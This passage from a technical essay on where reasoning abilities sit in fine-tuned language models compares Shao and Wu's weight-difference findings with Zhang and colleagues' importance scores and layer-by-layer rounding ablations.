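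The six pairs in the running case are distillations, so the revised figures give little support to the idea that triggering explains their gains. They don't rule it out either, because the vectors may have failed to trigger an ability that was there. For the 14B distillation, 82% of the steered tokens on MATH-500 fell into a category for restating the problem, which is unlikely to be the most useful thing the tuned model had learned.

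If the gains come on problems that the base model sometimes solves when it makes many attempts, the component may be triggering an ability the base model already has. A control experiment tries to bring out the ability without the component's change, using better prompts, worked examples or a steering vector. If any of these raises the base model's score as much as the graft did, the graft is not good evidence that the component contains the ability.

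Triggering also affects what it means to locate an ability in changed weights. Suppose that adding a vector $v$ to the residual stream makes later layers, which training has not changed, check the last step of a calculation. Fine-tuning could learn to add $v$ through the output projection:

$$\Delta W_O=v\,u^{\top},\qquad \Delta W_O\,r=(u\cdot r)\,v$$

Here $r$ is the heads' combined output, and $u$ is a direction that $r$ points in when a check would be useful. Reverting the output projection would remove the gain, and keeping only its change would restore it. The output projection would pass both tests, even though the weights that carry out the check would be identical in the two models. The down projection could also learn to add $v$, so another training run might put the trigger there.

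### Why two methods can name different components

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which weights a reasoning model can least afford to lose when someone compresses it. They had GPT-4o mark passages in 120 model answers that showed backtracking, uncertainty, testing an example or adding knowledge. For each matrix in each layer, they took the average output during one of these behaviours, subtracted the average over all text, and rescaled the result to get a direction $\tilde u$. Their importance score is roughly

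$$I=\left|\tilde u\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\right|$$

where $y$ is the matrix's output and $L$ is the model's loss on the marked passages. It estimates how much the loss would change if the output moved along that direction. In both the Llama 8B and Qwen 7B distillations, the up projection of the final layer's MLP stood out.

To check this, they rounded one matrix at a time in the Llama distillation to 3 bits, which leaves very few possible values for each weight. Besides AIME, they used FOLIO, a set of logic problems, and Temporal Sequences, a set of questions about when someone was free.

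| Matrix rounded | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| Up projection, final layer | 20.0 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 48.9 |
| Gate projection, final layer | 33.3 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 54.2 |
| Value projection, final layer | 43.3 | 68.0 | 79.6 | 63.6 |
| Up projection, layer 31 | 33.3 | 70.0 | 64.4 | 55.9 |
| Up projection, layer 1 | 6.7 | 64.5 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

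Rounding the final up projection, about 0.7% of the model's weights, lowered scores by 16.3 points on average. But rounding the first layer's up projection lowered them by 14.7, although it had the lowest importance score of all the up projections. Zhang and colleagues attribute the very low AIME result in the first-layer test to chance. In further AIME tests, with 4-bit and 5-bit rounding and with the Qwen distillation, rounding the final layer did more harm than rounding the first each time.

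They also report that rounding the final up projection produced much more gibberish than rounding the first one. They take this as further evidence of the final projection's importance, but gibberish is also a sign of general damage. The final MLP comes after every attention block, so it can affect only the choice of the next token. Damage there could spoil the wording of an answer even if the earlier layers' calculations were correct.

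Zhang and colleagues note that Shao and Wu had named a different component, the output projection. The two results are compatible, because a weight difference measures how far training moved a matrix, while the importance score measures how sensitive the tuned model is to the matrix's output. To a first approximation, the effect of a change depends on both its size and this sensitivity.

| Component | How far training moved its output | Effect on loss per unit moved | Effect of the change |
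|---|---|---|---|
| Output projection | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Final up projection | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The output projection ranks first by movement, and the up projection ranks first by sensitivity. Both measurements are correct, and the two changes matter about equally.

The studies also divided the network differently. Shao and Wu usually treated the output projections of all layers as one component, while Zhang and colleagues scored each matrix in each layer separately. Many output projections could matter a great deal together even if none stood out alone.

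The ranking also depends on which of the two models one examines. In the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, the final layer's output projection scored highest for uncertainty, and the up projection was not among that layer's top three matrices. Zhang and colleagues infer that distillation made the up projection important. They may be right, but a matrix's score can rise even if its own weights stay the same, because the gradient depends on the rest of the network.

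Zhang and colleagues didn't round any output projections in these tests, so the two candidates have not been compared directly. One could revert all the output projections of the 8B distillation in one test and only the final up projection in another, measuring accuracy, answer length and repetition each time. Together, the output projections contain about nine times as many weights as the final up projection, so each test would also need a matched control.
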